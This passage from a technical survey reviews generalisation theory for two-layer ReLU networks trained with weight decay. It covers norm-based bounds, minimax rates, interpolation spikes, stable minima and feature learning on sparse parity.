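Here g(u) is the match of a single neuron with direction u. Since the total variation of μ is at most V, the integral is at most V times the largest value of |g|. An infinitely wide network therefore matches the flips at most V times as well as the best single neuron, and this bound does not depend on the width.

A single neuron matches coin flips poorly. The contraction inequality, a standard result, lets us replace max(0, u·x̃ⱼ) by u·x̃ⱼ without lowering the average of the largest g. After this replacement, the largest g is the length of (1/n) Σⱼ sⱼ·x̃ⱼ. This vector is the endpoint of a random walk of n steps, each of length at most R, divided by n, so its average length is at most R/√n. Allowing output weights of both signs at most doubles the bound, so the best match averages at most 2VR/√n.

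Another standard argument, symmetrisation, turns this into a bound on the error. For a loss whose slope is at most one, such as the absolute error or the logistic loss, take the largest gap between the loss on new data and the training loss over all networks of norm at most V. Averaged over data sets, this gap is at most

4VR/√n.

If the inputs lie in the unit ball, R is √2. A linear function of slope one has a norm of at most 2, and for V = 2 and n = 10,000 the bound is 0.11. The bound does not depend on the input dimension or the number of neurons, even if there are infinitely many.

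In practice, the weight decay strength λ determines V. For labels between −1 and 1, an optimal network has a norm of at most 1/(2λ). With λ = 0.1, V is at most 5, and the bound falls to 0.1 at 80,000 data points. With λ = 0.01, reaching 0.1 takes eight million data points. The guarantee therefore holds but is often loose, and stronger weight decay tightens it but worsens the fit to the training data.

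By the same inequality, a network that reproduces n coin flips exactly, and so has a match of 1, must have a norm of at least √n/(2R) on average. This is 35 for 10,000 points in the unit ball. Labels that come from a fixed function of norm V can be fitted with a norm of at most V, however many there are. The norm therefore distinguishes learnable labels from random ones, unlike the bounds on the number of neurons.

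Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar suggest a related route through the slope of the learned function. They prove that its slope is at most

2(d + 2) + (2/λ)·(the mean of yⱼ²),

which is 208 for two inputs, λ = 0.01 and labels of 1 and −1. They note that standard arguments then give a generalisation bound. With many inputs, however, a limit on the slope alone is a weak restriction. The corresponding gap shrinks like n^(−1/d) for d > 2, so halving it with ten inputs takes about 1,000 times as much data. The slope bound itself rests on a bound on the average squared size of the neurons, which also limits the variation norm and so leads to the better rate above.

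### The number of cells enters through its logarithm

Wang and Lin (2024), in *Nonasymptotic Theory for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, do use the alignment of neurons inside cells to bound the error. They assume that the labels are f*(x) plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², where f* has a finite norm V that ignores biases, and that the inputs lie in the unit ball. They then prove that with a suitable λ, every global minimiser of the penalised loss at width m has a mean squared distance from f* of at most a constant times

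V²·m^(−(d+3)/d) + (σ² + V²)·√(d·log n/n),

with high probability and for large enough n. The first term comes from the finite width and vanishes as m grows. The second does not depend on m.

The logarithm comes from the number of cells, p. By chance, the noise correlates slightly with the outputs of the neurons in any given cell, typically by order σ/√n. The largest of p such correlations is only about √(2·ln p) times bigger. If λ is above that level, noise alone rarely leads the network to use a neuron in any cell. For 1,000 points in ten dimensions, p is about 5·10²³ and √(2·ln p) is about 10. So although the bound on the effective width is huge, it raises the level λ must exceed by a factor of only about ten.

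The proof uses effective width but does not need it. With Gaussian noise in place of coin flips, the single-neuron estimate above bounds the expected value of the largest correlation over all directions by 2σR/√n, without counting cells.

For narrow networks, Wang and Lin prove a second bound in which m·d·log n/n replaces the square root. As width grows, the smaller of the two bounds falls, rises and falls again. For d = 6, n = 1,000, V² = σ² = 1 and all constants set to one, it reaches 0.44 at width 3, rises to 0.50 at width 5 and then falls towards 0.41. Wang and Lin offer this as an explanation of double descent, in which test error follows the same pattern as models grow. But both bounds are upper bounds, so the actual error need not rise and fall with them.

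Wang and Lin's experiment tested only the alignment. They trained 100 neurons with the Adam optimiser on 1,000 noisy samples of cos(2πx). With λ = 0.01 the neurons lined up along a few directions within 10,000 passes through the data, and with λ = 0 they ended up spread over two wide sectors. Wang and Lin say they did not report a test of the error curve because practical training methods only approximate the global minimum and their limited attempts gave unstable results.

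### The best possible rates

Parhi and Nowak ask how close training with weight decay comes to the best possible method. They also assume a true function of bounded norm and Gaussian noise, and they leave the biases unpenalised. They prove that a global minimiser has a mean squared error of order

n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)),

up to logarithmic factors. This is the minimax rate, meaning that no method has a faster rate on the hardest function in the class. Methods whose predictions are linear in the labels, which include kernel methods and therefore the lazy regime, cannot do better than n^(−3/(d+3)) on their hardest function. The table shows how many times more data each needs to halve its error, ignoring logarithms.

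| Input dimension d | Weight decay | Best linear method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 20 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 2·10¹⁰ |

Wang and Lin prove a similar lower bound for networks that train only the output weights of random neurons, and it also worsens quickly as d grows. Both comparisons are worst-case, so a kernel method can still do well on a function that suits its kernel. They also ignore constants, which may depend on d.

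*Optimal rates of approximation by shallow ReLU$^k$ neural networks* (2023) derives the minimax rate from the size of the function class. Suppose we want a finite list of functions such that every function of norm at most one is within ε of some function on the list. The logarithm of the shortest such list's length is of order ε^(−2d/(d+3)). The best achievable error is found by choosing ε so that this logarithm is of the same order as n·ε², the amount of information in n noisy labels. Solving for ε² gives the rate above.

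By the approximation result of the previous section, ε^(−2d/(d+3)) is also the order of the number of neurons needed for an error of ε. At the optimal balance this number is about n^(d/(2d+3)), or 20 for 1,000 points in ten dimensions if we ignore constants. The relevant number is therefore the number of neurons needed to approximate the true function to the accuracy that the noise allows. The trained network can contain many more and still achieve the optimal rate.

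### When counting is enough

In one-dimensional classification, Safran and colleagues do get a generalisation guarantee from the number of straight pieces, because their bound on that number depends only on r, the width of the teacher network that generates the labels.

Each straight piece crosses zero at most once. For r = 5, the bound is 227 pieces, so the trained function changes sign at most 227 times. Such functions can't produce alternating labels on 229 points, so their VC dimension, the largest number of points they can label in every possible way, is 228. Standard theory bounds the error of any function in this class that classifies all training points correctly. With 95% confidence, the error is at most 36% for 10,000 training points and 5% for 100,000. If we counted all of the roughly 240,000 neurons that the theorem can require, the error bound would be useless at either sample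 size.

Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar give two reasons why the argument works in this case. First, classification error depends only on the sign of the output, so a tall tent between two data points does little harm if it is narrow, whereas in regression it can make the error very large. Second, the teacher keeps the number of pieces from growing with n. If labels on a line are chosen by coin flip, about half of all neighbouring pairs have different labels, so no teacher of fixed width exists and the guarantee rightly no longer applies.

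The guarantee covers training with very small steps once the average training loss has fallen below 1/n.

### Fewer neurons can make the error worse

For inputs on a line and penalised biases, the smallest-norm network that fits n noisy labels exactly has at most n − 1 kinks. Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023), in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, prove that this network's mean squared error on new data still goes to infinity as n grows, if the inputs are random and uniform between 0 and 1.

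The cause is the preference for few kinks. For example, four neighbouring points might have labels 0, 1, 1 and 0, with the middle two a distance ℓ apart and each outer point only ℓ/100 from the nearest middle point. Joining the points with straight lines puts a kink at each middle point and keeps the function at 1 between them. Extending the two steep outer lines until they meet merges the two kinks into one, which lowers the penalty. The lines meet halfway between the middle points, at a height of 51.

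Such a spike needs an unusually small gap on both sides. A gap has about a 1% chance of being less than a hundredth of the typical size, so a spike this tall appears roughly once in 10,000 places. Spikes ten times taller are a hundred times rarer, but their squared height is a hundred times larger, so spikes of every size contribute about equally to the mean squared error. Larger data sets contain taller spikes, so this error grows without limit, though by this estimate only like the logarithm of n.

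The same reasoning explains why the choice of error measure matters. If we average |f(x) − y|ᵖ with p below 2, tall spikes contribute less than short ones. Joshi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this error stays within a constant factor of the noise level, although its average over all possible data sets is infinite. If the inputs are evenly spaced, no gap is unusually small, and the error stays bounded for every p.

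Joining the points with straight lines also keeps the error within a constant factor of the noise for every p, although it usually takes more kinks. Here the sparser of the two exact fits is worse. Both functions have the smallest possible total change of slope, so the norm without biases does not distinguish them.

This is consistent with the norm bound, because fitting noise exactly makes the norm grow much faster than √n. Joshi and colleagues point out that balancing the training error against the norm avoids the problem, and under mild assumptions the test error then converges to the best possible value. A network with a small effective width can therefore still overfit severely when λ is too small for the noise.

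### Flat minima in many dimensions

A popular explanation for good generalisation without weight decay is that gradient descent prefers flat minima, where the loss curves gently. If the curvature in some direction is h, each step of size η multiplies a small displacement from the minimum in that direction by 1 − ηh, so gradient descent can settle only where the largest curvature is at most 2/η. Liang, Qiao and colleagues call such minima stable and study how well they generalise in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025).

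Scale every neuron so that |w| = 1. For inputs in the unit ball, Liang, Qiao and colleagues prove that a stable minimum with training loss L satisfies

Σₖ |aₖ|·gₖ ≤ 1/η − ½ + 2√(2L).

This resembles a limit on the norm, but the factor gₖ is small for neurons that are active on few data points. If the data points are spread evenly over the ball and the kink lies at distance t from the centre, gₖ behaves like (1 − t)^(d+2). For d = 10 and t = ½, this is 1/4,096. Such a neuron is active on about 4% of the data points, and a weight of 4,096 on it counts about as much as a weight of 1 on a neuron whose kink passes through the centre.

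In high dimensions the ball has room for exponentially many such neurons, each active in its own region near the edge. Liang, Qiao and colleagues use sums of these neurons to prove that no method can estimate all functions in this class with a mean squared error below the order of n^(−2/(d+1)). When d = 10, halving the error then takes 45 times as much data, compared with 3.4 times for functions of bounded norm. They also prove that the gap between training and test error at stable minima goes to zero at a rate of n^(−1/(2d+2)), up to logarithmic factors. Flatness therefore implies generalisation, but the amount of data needed grows exponentially with d.

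Their experiments show the same mechanism. They trained 2,048 neurons on 512 noisy samples of a linear function of ten inputs. With a step size of 0.9 and no weight decay, each neuron ended up active on at most 10% of the data, with large weights. With a step size of 0.01 and weight decay of 0.1, all neurons stayed active and their weights stayed small. The reported mean squared errors are 1.105 without weight decay and 0.055 with it. Liang, Qiao and colleagues call both training errors, but the noise had a variance of one, so a training error of 0.055 would mean that the network with weight decay had fitted the noise. The numbers make more sense as errors measured against the noise-free function.

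A second experiment varied the number of inputs from one to five and the number of data points, n, from 32 to 512. Without weight decay and with five inputs, the error fell only like n^(−0.1), so halving it would take about 1,000 times as much data. With weight decay it fell faster than n^(−0.5). The two settings had different step sizes (0.2 and 0.01), so the comparison does not isolate the effect of weight decay. The theory covers only inputs spread evenly over a ball, and other distributions may leave less room near the edge.

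### Compressing a learned network

A network with many directions can still be close to a small network. By the sampling argument of the previous section, 5,000 neurons can approximate even an infinitely wide ReLU network of norm 5 on the unit ball with a root mean square error of at most 0.1.

Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove a compression theorem for deeper networks. They study Bayesian neural networks, which start from Gaussian random weights and give more probability to weights that fit the data better. The output is scaled by 1/m, as in the mean-field limit, the inputs are lists of d values, each +1 or −1, and the number of layers is fixed. The theorem requires a bounded activation function, such as a sigmoid, so it does not cover the ReLU.

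The theorem concerns families of target functions, one for each d. An infinitely wide network can learn such a family from a number of samples polynomial in d if and only if networks of width polynomial in d can compute it with small error. In that case, a network of polynomial width also matches the learned infinite network to any chosen accuracy on all 2ᵈ inputs.

The proof measures the complexity of a target by how unlikely random weights are to fit it. For a network of width m, this probability falls like e^(−m·s), where s is the complexity per neuron. If s is small, the data strongly affect only a limited number of directions in the space of a layer's activations. Vaintrob and Hänni sample a moderate number of neurons, keep their values along these directions and replace everything else with fresh random numbers, which barely changes the output. For the converse, they replace each neuron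 of a small network with many slightly perturbed copies, which shows that random weights are not too unlikely to compute nearly the same function.

These networks need not have a small effective width, because much of each neuron stays random. The theorem links learnability to whether a network of modest size can compute the target, much as the minimax rate depends on how few neurons can approximate the true function. Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that practical training finds the Bayesian solution or that their constants are practical.

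### Selecting inputs

Feature learning can also reduce the number of samples needed by identifying which input coordinates matter. A standard test is sparse parity, where each input is a list of d values, each ±1, and the label is the product of k of them. Kernel methods need on the order of dᵏ samples, which is 100 million for d = 100 and k = 4.

Göring, Nam and colleagues (*A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, 2025) trained shallow ReLU networks with 512 neurons on this task, using gradient descent with weight decay and added noise. Below a critical number of samples, the networks learned nothing about the target. Above that number, the error fell quickly, and a few neurons became strongly aligned with the target while most stayed close to their starting state.

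A theory in which each neuron is an independent draw from one shared distribution predicted roughly when learning starts in these runs, but greatly underestimated the improvement afterwards. A revised theory gave each input coordinate its own adjustable variance, so that weights on relevant inputs could grow and weights on irrelevant ones could shrink. It matched the measured errors across data set sizes and noise levels.

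The theory worked once it was corrected in how it treats the inputs, not the number of neurons. Göring and colleagues describe the small number of specialised neurons as a consequence of input selection. In a 2026 version of the work, *How feature learning breaks the curse of dimensionality in isotropic data*, they prove that the number of samples the revised theory needs to start learning depends on k rather than d. The proof applies to the theory's equations. The evidence for trained networks is that those equations match experiments on sparse parity and on functions of a single direction.
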